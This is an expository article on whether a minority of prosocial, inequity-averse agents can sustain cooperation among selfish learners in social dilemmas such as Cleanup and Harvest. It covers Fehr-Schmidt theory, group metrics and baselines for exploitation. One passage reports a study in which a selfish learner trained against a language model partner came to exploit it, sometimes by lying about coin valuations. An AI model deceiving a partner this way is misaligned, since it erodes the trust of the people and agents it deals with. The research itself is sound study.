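# Whether a minority of prosocial agents can sustain cooperation among selfish learners

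## Social dilemmas, selfish learners and inequity aversion

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by acting selfishly, but everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated. Fishing crews that share one stock face such a dilemma, as do farmers who depend on one irrigation canal and would each rather leave the dredging to their neighbours. Economists study these dilemmas in laboratories with paid volunteers. Computer scientists study them with learning agents, which are programs that start with no knowledge of a game and improve by trial and error.

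When Fehr and Schmidt (1999) published *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, almost all economic models assumed that people pursue only their own material interest. The paper proposed instead that some people care only about their own payoff and that others also dislike unequal outcomes. Groups of learning agents can contain the same mixture. A selfish learner adjusts its behaviour to raise only its own reward from the game, while a prosocial agent learns from a signal that also depends on what others receive. A few prosocial agents may keep the whole group cooperating, or the selfish learners may exploit their cooperation. The outcome depends heavily on the rules of the game and on the form of the prosocial preference.

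### Two curves that define a dilemma

The standard laboratory game makes the conflict easy to compute. In the version that Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, restate, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether they contributed or not. A token in the pot returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it up. If each player either gives everything or gives nothing, one player's payoffs look like this:

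| Other players who give everything | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for giving everything | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Payoff for giving nothing | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |

A player earns 12 tokens more by giving nothing than by giving everything, whatever the others give. Yet if all four players give nothing, they earn 20 tokens each, compared with 32 each if they all give everything.

The rows of this table can be drawn as two curves to form a Schelling diagram, which plots what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of other cooperators. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used such plots for either-or choices, such as whether to wear a hockey helmet or respect a whaling quota, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many others choose each way. He paid particular attention to k, the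 smallest number of cooperators who do better than they would if nobody cooperated. In the token game k is 3, since three contributors earn 24 each and two earn only 16. A coalition of three benefits its members but isn't stable, because each of them could earn 36 by dropping out. The fourth player, who gives nothing, earns 44.

In a game that lasts a thousand steps, nobody makes one choice between cooperating and defecting. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore sort whole policies into cooperating and defecting ones, a policy being the rule by which an agent picks its actions. Write R_c(ℓ) for the average payoff of the cooperators in a group that contains ℓ of them, and R_d(ℓ) for the average payoff of the defectors in that group. A player with x cooperators among its companions then faces a choice between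 R_c(x+1) and R_d(x), because its own cooperation would add one to the count. A game with N players is a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

1. Everyone prefers full cooperation to full defection: R_c(N) > R_d(0).
2. A cooperator prefers full cooperation to being the only one who cooperates: R_c(N) > R_c(1).
3. Defection pays more than cooperation, R_d(x) > R_c(x+1), when few others cooperate (the fear property), when many others do (the greed property), or in both cases.

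Hughes, Leibo and colleagues write the lone cooperator's payoff as R_c(0), which, read literally, would be an average over zero cooperators. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) state the intended comparison in *OpenSocialJax*: cooperating versus defecting, given the same number of other cooperators.

Fear and greed are different reasons to defect, and some two-player games involve only one of them. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) classifies the Prisoner's Dilemma as having both, and the token game above also has both. Chicken has only greed, because a player gains by defecting against a cooperator but does better by cooperating against a defector. Stag Hunt has only fear, because cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator but is risky if the partner might defect. This difference matters a great deal for a minority of cooperators. Where fear is absent, even a selfish player surrounded by defectors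 gains by cooperating, and the remaining conflict is over who has to cooperate.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues follow the sociologist Peter Kollock in dividing many-player dilemmas into two kinds. In a public-goods dilemma, a player must give something up to provide a benefit that everybody shares, and a free rider leaves that work to others. In a commons dilemma, a player gains by taking from a shared resource that the group can exhaust, and a free rider relies on others to hold back.

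They built one game of each kind, both on a two-dimensional grid with five agents. The only positive reward in either game is an apple, worth 1 to whoever eats it. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 cells centred on itself, and can move, turn and fire a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's, while a miss subtracts nothing. Nobody receives the fine, so each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51.

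Cleanup is the public-goods game. Apples grow in an orchard, and waste collects in a river some distance away. On each step new waste appears with probability 0.5 until the river reaches saturation, and apples grow more slowly the more waste there is. Each training episode starts with a saturated river, at which point no apples grow at all, so nobody earns anything until some agent walks to the river and clears waste with a cleaning beam. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues give the chance of regrowth on a given step as

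P(apple) = p × (H − F) / (H − A)

where F is the fraction of the river that waste covers, H the fraction at which growth stops, and A the fraction below which growth runs at its maximum rate p. For learning agents they set p = 0.03, H = 0.32 and A = 0. A clean river thus gives a 3 per cent chance, a river with 16 per cent waste gives 1.5 per cent, and from 32 per cent upwards the chance is zero. The 2018 supplement puts saturation at 40 per cent instead. Its growth formula, 0.125x for a river at saturation x, looks inverted, since the main text has growth falling as waste accumulates. In every version the river and the orchard lie apart, and no agent can clean and eat at the same time.

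In Harvest, the commons game, apples regrow without any work, but only near other apples. The chance that an apple reappears on an empty spot depends on how many apples are within two grid steps of it. The chance per timestep is 0.05 for three or more apples, 0.02 for two, 0.005 for one, and zero for none. If the neighbouring apples stay in place, the average wait is 20, 50 or 200 timesteps. Once a patch has lost its last apple, it stays bare until the episode ends at timestep 1,000. Agents cooperate by holding back, picking where apples are dense and sparing the ones that link two patches.

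Whether either game is a dilemma depends on what cooperating and defecting policies would earn in it, which nobody can work out by hand from the rules. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues therefore trained agents to follow each kind of policy by changing their abilities or rewards. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small extra reward for the group's success. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking where apples were sparse. The payoff curves they measured after training met the conditions for a social dilemma in both games.

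Hughes, Zhu and colleagues also measured payoffs in Cleanup with human players. They had 120 volunteers play a version with adjusted parameters and counted as a cooperator anyone who cleaned for at least 76 of an episode's 2,000 steps. Players ate an average of 372.2 apples each in groups where everyone cooperated and 109.6 in groups where everyone defected. A single defector among four cooperators ate 465.5, more than in a fully cooperating group, so there was an incentive to defect out of greed. There was no such incentive from fear, because a single cooperator among four defectors ate 150.0, more than in a group where everyone defected. However, players were classified by how they had played, and groups with many cleaners may also have differed in skill or effort. Guo and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning roles beforehand, telling copies of one language model to care either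 about the whole group or only about their own score. They also found greed without fear in their variant of Cleanup. In their variant of Harvest, they found both greed and fear, since defecting paid more however many companions cooperated.

A selfish player among free riders in Cleanup therefore has some reason to clean, if it can discover that reason. A selfish player in the same position in Harvest has no reason to cooperate, at least on the curves of Guo and colleagues.

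### How a selfish learner comes to defect

Each agent in these experiments learns independently, from its own experience and with its own neural network, and treats the other players as a changing part of its environment. The network takes what the agent currently sees and outputs a probability for each of the eight to ten available actions. It also estimates the situation's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less.

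After a few steps of play, the learning algorithm compares the reward that the agent collected, plus the estimated value of where it ended up, with the value it had estimated at the start. If the result beats the estimate, the algorithm makes the actions just taken more likely in similar situations; if the result falls short, it makes them less likely. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues used a common form of this method called advantage actor-critic, with 24 copies of each agent playing at once to generate experience. In symbols, the network's weights move in the direction

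∇ log π(a|s) × A, with A = (discounted reward over the next k steps) + γ^k V(s′) − V(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, V is the estimated value, s′ is the situation k steps later, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. For a selfish learner, the expression includes no other agent's reward.

When an agent in Harvest picks an apple, it immediately receives a reward of 1, and the update makes picking more likely. If the apple was one of three around a bare spot, the expected wait for a new apple there rises from 20 steps to 50, but that loss comes later and falls on whoever would have eaten the missing fruit. If the five agents forage alike, the picker bears about a fifth of it. Discounting reduces the loss further. With γ = 0.99, the value that Hughes, Zhu and colleagues use, an apple 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of an apple now, and one 300 steps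 away for 0.05. In the meantime, the other four agents have moved, picked and perhaps fired their beams, so any remaining signal is very noisy.

In Cleanup, the loss comes before the gain instead of after it, with the same result. An agent that cleans gives up apples now, and when the extra apples grow later, the agents who stayed in the orchard reach them first.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when, over a short enough horizon, the most rewarding policy is always a defecting one. Both games fit that definition. Cooperation is even harder when agents learn simultaneously, because restraint that was rewarded while others were also restrained stops being rewarded once one of them learns to over-harvest, and the others then learn in a depleted orchard. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which unmodified self-interested agents failed to learn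 to cooperate in social dilemmas.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of rewarding every agent for the group's total, because it assumes away the conflict they want to study. It also tends to produce "lazy" agents, which do little because their teammates' work already earns them the reward. And it requires someone to control every agent's reward, so it can't be used when the group is assumed to include selfish learners.

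### Guilt and envy in a payoff function

Fehr and Schmidt's alternative leaves each player with its own interests and adds a dislike of unequal outcomes, which they call inequity aversion. For n players with payoffs x_1 to x_n, the utility of player i is

U_i = x_i − (α_i / (n − 1)) × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − (β_i / (n − 1)) × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The first sum adds up how far each richer player is ahead of player i, and the second adds up how far each poorer player is behind. Gaps between two other players do not count. The weight α measures aversion to being behind (disadvantageous inequity aversion, or "envy"), and β measures aversion to being ahead (advantageous inequity aversion, or "guilt"). In a learning agent, "envy" and "guilt" are only names for terms in the formula and do not imply feelings. A selfish player has α = β = 0. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the weight of inequality from growing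 with the size of the group.

Take five players who have earned 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 apples, and give all of them α = 2 and β = 0.4:

| Own payoff | Sum of gaps to richer players ÷ 4 | Sum of gaps to poorer players ÷ 4 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0 | 10 − 50 − 0 = −40 |
| 20 | 15 | 2.5 | 20 − 30 − 1 = −11 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 30 − 15 − 3 = 12 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 15 | 40 − 5 − 6 = 29 |
| 50 | 0 | 25 | 50 − 0 − 10 = 40 |

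Guilt at this strength still leaves the richest player with the highest utility, but it changes which sacrifices are worth making. Suppose the richest player gives up one apple and each of the other four thereby gains g apples. Every gap shrinks by 1 + g, so the richest player's utility changes by β(1 + g) − 1. With β = 0.4, the sacrifice raises its utility if g exceeds 1.5. An hour at the river can therefore be worthwhile for the richest player, but only if it provides the others with enough apples.

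Fehr and Schmidt restrict the weights to 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α. In a two-player game, someone who is ahead with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1 they would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind with α = 4 would pay a dollar to make the other lose 1.25 dollars, and Fehr and Schmidt think behaviour in bargaining and public-goods experiments suggests that at least some people are like this. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues describe the evidence for β ≤ α, the assumption that envy outweighs guilt, as mixed.

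The two weights also encourage different actions. A guilty player can reduce its penalty by contributing or taking less. An envious player needs a way to reduce the rewards of players who are ahead of it, which in Cleanup and Harvest is the fining beam.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The formula compares one final payoff per player. In a grid game, apples arrive one at a time, and on most steps most agents receive nothing. Suppose agent A eats an apple on step 1 and agent B eats one on step 2. Applied at each step, the formula would penalize A for guilt on the first step and for envy on the second, although the two have earned the same by then. An agent that had been cleaning since the episode began would receive no envy penalty on a step when nobody ate.

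Hughes, Leibo and colleagues solve this by giving every player a running score that fades:

e_t = γλ e_(t−1) + r_t

On each step the old score shrinks by the factor γλ, where γ is the discount factor again and λ is a second number that the experimenter chooses, and then the new reward r_t comes on top. With γλ = 0.9 for illustration, A's score after step 2 is 0.9 and B's is 1, a gap of only 0.1. The agent that has been cleaning stands at 0, clearly behind both. The signal from which agent i learns on step t is then

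u_i = r_i − (α_i / (N − 1)) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − (β_i / (N − 1)) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

with every r and e taken at step t. (The published equation has an index slip in the guilt term; the line above follows the static formula.) The agents also observe the running scores of all five players on every step, including players outside their window. That is a generous assumption, since in many real commons nobody knows what the others have taken.

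After trying a range of weights, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues settled on α = 5 and β = 0.05. The guilt weight of 0.05 is not comparable to the 0.4 in the table, because the penalty recurs on every step until the score has faded. With γλ = 0.9, eating an apple that no other player matches brings a total penalty of 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5, half the apple's value.

The timing of the penalty may matter as much as its size. The damage from overpicking appears hundreds of steps later, but the inequality appears as soon as an apple is picked. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues call this an "early warning system" because the penalty comes soon enough after the act for the learner's update to connect the two.

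Inequity aversion changes the signal an agent learns from but not its extrinsic return, which is apples minus fines. An agent can therefore do well by its learning signal while eating very little. In a group of five where everyone is inequity-averse, being ahead of the others lowers a free rider's learning signal. If only one or two are inequity-averse, the rest learn from apples and fines alone, and their updates don't reflect whether anyone has fallen behind. Fehr and Schmidt had already found that, in theory, a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing under some rules, while under others a few fair-minded players can give a selfish majority reason to contribute. What happens among learning agents when only some of the five care how the others fare?

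## What counts as stabilising cooperation and what counts as exploitation

When Guo and colleagues put five different language models together in a variant of Cleanup, a single cooperative model kept the river clean enough for apples to grow, which lowered its own return. It arguably stabilised cooperation, since the group kept its public good, but the river can stay clean even if no other model cooperates. Whether the others exploited it depends on what one thinks it would otherwise have earned. Studies of mixed groups disagree partly because they use different criteria for cooperation and different baselines for exploitation.

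### Three senses of stabilising

A prosocial minority can stabilise cooperation in three senses, and a group may achieve any one of them without the others. The minority may keep the group's return high, no matter who does the work. It may lead the selfish agents themselves to clean, contribute or hold back. Or it may make cooperation durable, so that it survives when a newcomer replaces a member or when a member keeps learning.

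In a game with five players, each starts with 10 tokens, and every token contributed pays *a* tokens to each player, including the contributor. If *a* = 0.4 and two players contribute everything while three contribute nothing, the group ends up with 70 tokens, compared with 50 if nobody contributes. The two contributors have raised the group's return by 40 per cent without changing anyone else's behaviour.

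Punishment can increase the number of apples a group eats while lowering its collective return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five Harvest players eats 30 apples when nobody holds back and 60 when everyone does. One player must punish each of the other four once per episode to make them hold back. The group then eats 300 apples instead of 150, but each punishment takes 51 off the group's return, so the return falls from 150 to 96. To separate the two effects, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues plot the apples eaten in Harvest separately from the collective return, which includes fines.

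Agents that trained together may cooperate only with one another, so durability needs a separate test. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, froze a trained language model and then trained a new selfish learner against it. In their game, two players exchange one message each and then propose how to divide some coins, which are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. The frozen model had learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and punish greedy ones, and the newcomer learned to cooperate with it. When the frozen partner was instead GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model run at low reasoning effort, the newcomer began to gain at its partner's expense after about 50 training steps, sometimes by lying about which of them valued the coins more. Both experiments tested a change of partner, but because the partner was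 frozen, they could not show whether the cooperative model would have stayed cooperative if it had kept learning too.

### What the usual group metrics leave out

If all players share one reward, that reward is enough to measure their success. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) argued that no single number can do this for a group with conflicting interests, and proposed four: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Peace measures how rarely players hit one another with a beam. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) still uses all four. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues kept the first three, under the name "collective return" for efficiency, and added the amount of waste cleaned in Cleanup. For N players and an episode of T steps, the three shared metrics are

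U = Σ R_i / T

E = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N Σ R_i)

S = (1/N) Σ t_i

each averaged over episodes. R_i is player i's extrinsic return, and t_i is the average step on which that player receives a positive reward.

Collective return (U) does not depend on who contributed. In the token game with a = 0.4, the group earns 60 tokens whether one player contributes all 10 of its tokens and the others nothing, or all five contribute 2 each. In the first case, the contributor ends up with 4 tokens and the other four with 14 each, while in the second everyone has 12.

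Equality (E) would distinguish those two groups, but it compares rewards, not work. It reaches its maximum of 1 when nobody contributes and everyone keeps 10 tokens, and falls to 0.83 when two of the five contribute everything, so a high equality score is not evidence of cooperation. The formula can also give values outside its intended range of 0 to 1 when returns are negative. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents in Cleanup that could pay each other out of their own rewards. One ended up at about +100 and the other at about −60, which gives an equality of −1.

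Sustainability (S) is the average time at which rewards arrive. Players who pick apples steadily through a 1,000-step Harvest episode score about 500, and players who strip the orchard evenly over the first 200 steps score about 100. For groups of language models that share a resource, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) measures how long the resource lasts and what share of actions take more than it can replace. The second is closer to a measure of behaviour, especially when computed for each agent.

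None of these metrics shows whether one agent is doing all the work. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) measured this by applying the equality formula to the number of cleaning actions instead of rewards. They also replaced 2N with 2(N − 1), so that the score is 0 when one agent does everything. They trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Some pairs learned from the average of both agents' rewards, and others from a signal that combined altruism with a preference for equal rewards. Both kinds of pair did almost the same amount of cleaning in total, but in all ten runs with the averaged reward, one agent did all of it, so labour equality was 0.0, compared with 0.74 for the other pairs. The pairs with a single cleaner also earned 42 per cent less in total.

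Dividing labour can be efficient, because an agent that stays at the river saves the walk to the orchard. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues found large collective returns in Cleanup when all five agents were guilty, with two agents doing most of the cleaning. The agent that cleans isn't always the one that loses, either. In Chelărescu's pair, the agent at −60 collected the apples but gave its partner too much reward for cleaning. Identifying who loses requires each agent's return and something to compare it with.

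### Three baselines for exploitation

A selfish agent exploits a prosocial one when it gains from the other's cooperation at the other's expense. That expense can mean that the prosocial agent earns less than its selfish co-players (the co-player baseline), less than it would earn by defecting in the same group (the switching baseline), or less than it would earn if everyone defected (the all-defect baseline). The token game, again with two full contributors and three free riders, shows how far these can diverge:

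| | a = 0.4 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each contributor | 8 | 12 |
| Each free rider | 18 | 22 |
| A contributor who stops while the other continues | 14 | 16 |
| Everyone, if nobody contributes | 10 | 10 |

At a = 0.4, the free riders exploit the contributors by every baseline. At a = 0.6, they do so by every baseline except all-defect, because the contributors now earn more than they would if nobody contributed. The contributors still earn 10 tokens less than the free riders, and each would still earn more by not contributing.

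That verdict depends on how many players contribute. With m full contributors, each earns 10 × a × m, which exceeds 10 once m is greater than 1/a. The minimum number of contributors, Schelling's k, is therefore three at a = 0.4 and two at a = 0.6. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of test games for language models, includes a version with the same five players and 10 tokens but a = 0.32, where the minimum is four. Adding contributors doesn't change the verdict under the other two baselines, because a contributor always ends up 10 tokens behind a free rider and would always gain 10 × (1 − a) by stopping.

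In what *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calls a strict social dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do. Every cooperator therefore earns less than its switching baseline, even when nobody is free riding. If all five players contribute at a = 0.4, for example, each earns 20 but could earn 26 by stopping. It would be strange to call all five exploited. The baseline measures the temptation to defect in such cases, and it indicates exploitation only if some free rider is gaining.

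The verdict also depends on what "the same group" holds fixed. The table holds the other players' contributions fixed, but if a partner reacts to the agent, the comparison should hold fixed the rule the partner follows. Piche and colleagues give an example from a game in which two players claim shares of items that they value differently. An agent that always claimed its fair share averaged 102.7 points against one of their trained models, which earned 134.0, so the model exploited it under the co-player baseline. But an agent that always claimed everything led the same model to claim more too, and averaged only 86.5. Two such greedy agents earned 82.5 each. The fair agent was therefore not exploited on average under the switching and all-defect baselines. Against a greedy agent, it earned 68.3 to the other's 141.7, so it was exploited under every baseline.

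Two selfish learners can settle into a similar arrangement. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) modelled two players who each learn how often to cooperate after the partner has cooperated and after it has defected. A lone defector earned 5, mutual cooperators 3 each, mutual defectors 1 each and a lone cooperator 0. From some starting points, learning led to a stable state in which one player cooperated more and earned less. Fujimoto and Kaneko call this exploitation, judging the player's payoff against its partner's. Yet the disadvantaged player still earned more than it would have under mutual defection, and it could not gain by defecting more because its partner would have punished it.

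The all-defect baseline becomes harder to apply when agents learn, because somebody has to decide what "everyone defects" would look like. Chelărescu uses the return that an agent earns when all agents learn independently and selfishly:

exploitation = max(0, return under selfish learning − return when cooperating)

This measure understates exploitation when selfish learners do badly. In one of Chelărescu's games, an agent can give up 1 to pull a lever that lets its partner leave through a door and collect a prize. With a prize of 1.1, selfish learners stayed where they were and earned 0, so an agent that pulled the lever and got nothing in return counted as exploited. With a prize of 10, both selfish learners went to the closed door and lost 1 each, so an agent that lost 1 at the lever while its partner collected 10 would have had an exploitation score of zero. The measure has the same weakness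 in Cleanup, where nobody eats unless someone cleans, so a cleaner who eats a single apple is better off than under universal defection.

Some authors write about exploitation without making any of these comparisons. Piche and colleagues call an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner isn't cooperating, which describes behaviour, not payoffs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable" because cooperation required the whole group to be guilty. That is evidence that a guilty minority fails to stabilise cooperation, but it doesn't by itself show how much the minority loses.

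### A lone volunteer and a punisher

*M3-BENCH* also includes a volunteer's dilemma, in which each of five players receives 8 if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer gives up 3. A lone volunteer earns 5 while the others earn 8, but if it stopped, everyone would earn 0. It is therefore exploited under the co-player baseline but not under the other two. If a second player also volunteers, the first still earns 5 but could earn 8 by not volunteering, so it is now exploited under the switching baseline as well.

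Cleanup can resemble this game. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of purely selfish learners, and in all ten runs one agent became the cleaner while the other took almost all the apples. So a lone cleaner need not have prosocial preferences, and getting far less than its partner doesn't prove that it would do better by stopping. Such a pair seems better described as unequal than as exploitative.

A punisher gives up some reward each time it fines someone, but it can still come out ahead. In the Harvest example above, it ends up with 56 apples' worth of reward, compared with 10 for each player it hit and the 30 it would earn itself if nobody held back. Whether it would gain if it stopped fining depends on how long the others would keep holding back. It would gain 4 if they never relearned, but lose 26 if they went back to overpicking. The player who takes advantage of the punisher may be another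 cooperator, since one who held back unprompted and left the fining to the punisher would earn the full 60.

### Worse off but content

Suppose that one of the two contributors at a = 0.4 is an altruist who values each token that others receive at half a token of its own. The other four players receive 62 tokens between them, so its utility is 8 + 31 = 39. If it stopped contributing, it would have 14 tokens and the others 46, for a utility of 37. If nobody contributed, its utility would be 30. It ends up with fewer tokens than by any of the three baselines, but by its own preferences it has the best of these outcomes. (An inequity-averse player in its place would not be content, because it dislikes being behind the free riders. How many such players it takes to sustain contributions is a matter for equilibrium analysis.)

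One can reasonably argue that nobody exploits this altruist, because it gets what it wants, as a donor does, and would refuse to trade places with a free rider. If we count only its tokens, we judge it by preferences it doesn't have.

The argument against a test based on utility is that the experimenter chose the altruist's preferences. An agent that puts enough weight on others' rewards could earn nothing and still have high utility, so the test would never detect exploitation in the agents that are easiest to exploit. The altruist may also disappear, however high its utility, if agents with low returns are the first to run out of resources or the last to be copied. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) measures exploitation in payoffs for agents that give some weight to a partner's welfare. An agent with a weight of 0.6 kept cooperating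 with a partner whose weight was zero, and fell 5 points further behind in every round. The paper calls this exploitation, although the agent was pursuing its own objective.

Extrinsic return is the better measure of exploitation because it is the only quantity that both kinds of agent collect, and it is what the free rider gains. The prosocial agent's own learning signal is still worth recording because it helps predict whether the agent will keep cooperating. An agent whose signal favours contributing has no reason to learn to stop, however little extrinsic return it earns. But an agent whose signal penalises it for earning less than others may stop even while it earns more than it would under universal defection.

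## How many fair-minded players cooperation needs in theory

Fehr and Schmidt worked out how much a group will cooperate if some players are inequity-averse and the rest are selfish. They analysed a public-goods game in which players can only contribute, and another in which they can also pay to punish each other afterwards. An inequity-averse minority cannot sustain contributions without punishment, but one such player may be enough to make everyone contribute when punishment is possible. The proof of this second result depends on assumptions that learning agents may not meet.

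### Contributions without punishment

The first game is the token game again, now with n players who start with y tokens each and choose at the same time. If player i contributes g_i, its payoff is

x_i = y − g_i + a × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n), where 1/n < a < 1

A player who contributes a token gets a back, and so loses 1 − a. Every other player gains a, so the contributor falls by exactly one token relative to each of them. If the contributor was ahead of everyone, this reduces its guilt penalty by β, the largest reduction one token can bring. A player with a + β < 1 therefore does best to contribute nothing, whatever the others do. With a = 0.4, this applies to anyone whose β is below 0.6, so a free rider need not be wholly selfish.

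Let k be the number of these free riders, and suppose the remaining n − k players all contribute the same amount. A contributor who takes back one token gains 1 − a. It also comes one token closer to each free rider, which saves α × k / (n − 1) in envy. But it moves one token ahead of each fellow contributor, which costs β × (n − k − 1) / (n − 1) in guilt. It keeps contributing only if the guilt at least cancels the two gains, and that condition simplifies to

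k / (n − 1) ≤ (a + β − 1) / (α + β)

If every contributor meets this condition, the group has an equilibrium with positive contributions, in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Envy makes the condition harder to meet. Since Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β and that β is below 1, the right-hand side is always below a/2. So if k / (n − 1) is a/2 or more, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

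(The 1999 proposition says "more than a/2". Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, objected that this leaves out the boundary case, which several experiments fall on. Fehr and Schmidt (2005), in a reply also called *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, admitted a typo and pointed out that their proof covers the boundary.)

Because a is below 1, a/2 is below one half, so there must be fewer free riders than half of n − 1. This makes the contributors a majority of the group. An inequity-averse minority therefore cannot sustain contributions in this one-shot game.

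With five players and a = 0.4, a single free rider is too many, since 1/4 exceeds 0.2. Suppose the contributors have α and β both equal to 1, which is just outside the permitted range and more favourable to cooperation than any values within it. Each contributor who takes back a token gains 0.6 in earnings and 0.25 in reduced envy, a total of 0.85, against only 0.75 in added guilt. Their own preferences therefore lead them to stop contributing, even though they will earn less. With endowments of 10 tokens, the four were earning 16 each and will earn 10 once everybody has stopped, so the free rider was not exploiting them by the all-defect baseline.

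With a = 0.6, the group can tolerate one free rider, since 1/4 is below 0.3, but only if the other four feel strong guilt and envy that is not much stronger than their guilt, so that α < 3β − 1.6. Since α can't be smaller than β, this requires β above 0.8. Contributors with β = 0.9 and α = 1 barely meet the condition, because they would gain 0.65 and lose 0.675 by taking back a token. At α = 1.2 they would stop contributing. In their 2005 reply, Fehr and Schmidt describe even β = 0.8 as quite extreme, because such a person would give up a dollar to provide a poorer person with 25 cents. Tolerating two free riders out of five would require a to exceed 1, so at least four of the five must be willing contributors.

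The majority requirement depends on the assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt. The evidence for this is mixed in people, and in learning agents the experimenter sets both weights. Suppose that two of five players have β = 0.95 and no envy, and that a = 0.8. If either of them took back a token, they would gain 0.2 but lose 0.95/4 ≈ 0.24 to guilt towards the other, so both keep contributing even though the other three free ride. The two contributors earn 16 tokens each, and the free riders earn 26 each. A minority that feels guilt but not envy can thus raise the group's return when contributions are productive enough, but nothing in this game can make a selfish player contribute, because they always lose 1 − a on each token they put in.

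### Adding a punishment stage

In the other game, players see what everyone contributed and can then reduce each other's payoffs. Taking one token from another player costs the punisher c tokens, with c between 0 and 1. A selfish player never punishes, because the game ends after this stage and punishing would only lose it tokens. An envious player may punish a free rider who is ahead, because each token it takes away narrows the gap between them by 1 − c.

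Fehr and Schmidt consider a group of n′ "conditionally cooperative enforcers" among players who are entirely selfish. The enforcers can hold everyone to full contribution if each of them satisfies

a + β ≥ 1 and c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)]

The condition on β makes an enforcer willing to contribute when everyone else does. The condition on c makes its threat credible, meaning that once somebody has held back, the enforcer prefers to punish. For five players, and enforcers with α = 4 and β = 0.6, the limits on c are:

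| Enforcers among the five players | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing must cost less than (tokens per token taken) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The limit rises with more enforcers partly because an enforcer who left the punishing to the others would earn more than they did and feel guilty. With a single enforcer, the limit does not depend on the guilt weight and equals α / [(n − 1)(1 + α)]. However envious the enforcer is, this stays below 1 / (n − 1), which is 0.25 in a group of five and 0.11 in a group of ten. A larger group lowers this limit but is more likely to contain somebody with a very high α, so Fehr and Schmidt leave the overall effect of group size open.

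Suppose one of the five players is an enforcer, a = 0.4, c = 0.1, and everyone starts with 10 tokens. If all five contribute everything, they earn 20 each. If one selfish player contributes nothing, it has 26 before punishment and the others have 16. The enforcer then takes 11.11 tokens from the free rider at a cost of 1.11, which leaves both with 14.89. The free rider would have earned 5.11 more by contributing. In equilibrium, everyone therefore contributes everything, the enforcer never has to punish, and nobody earns more than the enforcer.

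However, the proof has a gap. It shows that an enforcer wouldn't gain by punishing the free rider less, but it doesn't rule out a gain from punishing the other contributors as well, and in this example there is one. After paying 1.11 tokens to punish the free rider, the enforcer has 14.89 while the other three contributors still have 16, so with α = 4 its utility is 14.89 − 3.33 = 11.56. If it instead took 11.67 tokens from the free rider and 1.67 from each of the other three, all five players would end up with 14.33 tokens and its utility would be 14.33. The free rider would still do worse than by contributing, so full contribution remains an equilibrium and the limit of 0.20 doesn't change, but the threat that sustains it now includes punishing players who contributed everything.

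A lone enforcer that felt envy but no guilt (β = 0) would not sustain cooperation. It would free ride by keeping its 10 tokens, since nobody else would punish it. It would then have at least as much as every other player, so it would have no reason to punish anyone, and the selfish players would have no reason to contribute.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed a mixture of preferences that they had chosen to fit bargaining experiments: 60 per cent of people have a β of 0.25 or less, 30 per cent combine β = 0.6 with α = 1, and 10 per cent combine β = 0.6 with α = 4. Without punishment and with a = 0.5, a randomly drawn group of four can sustain contributions only if all four have β = 0.6, and the chance of that is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent. If members can punish each other, with a = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the group needs one member with α = 4 or two with α = 1, and the chance of that is 61 per cent.

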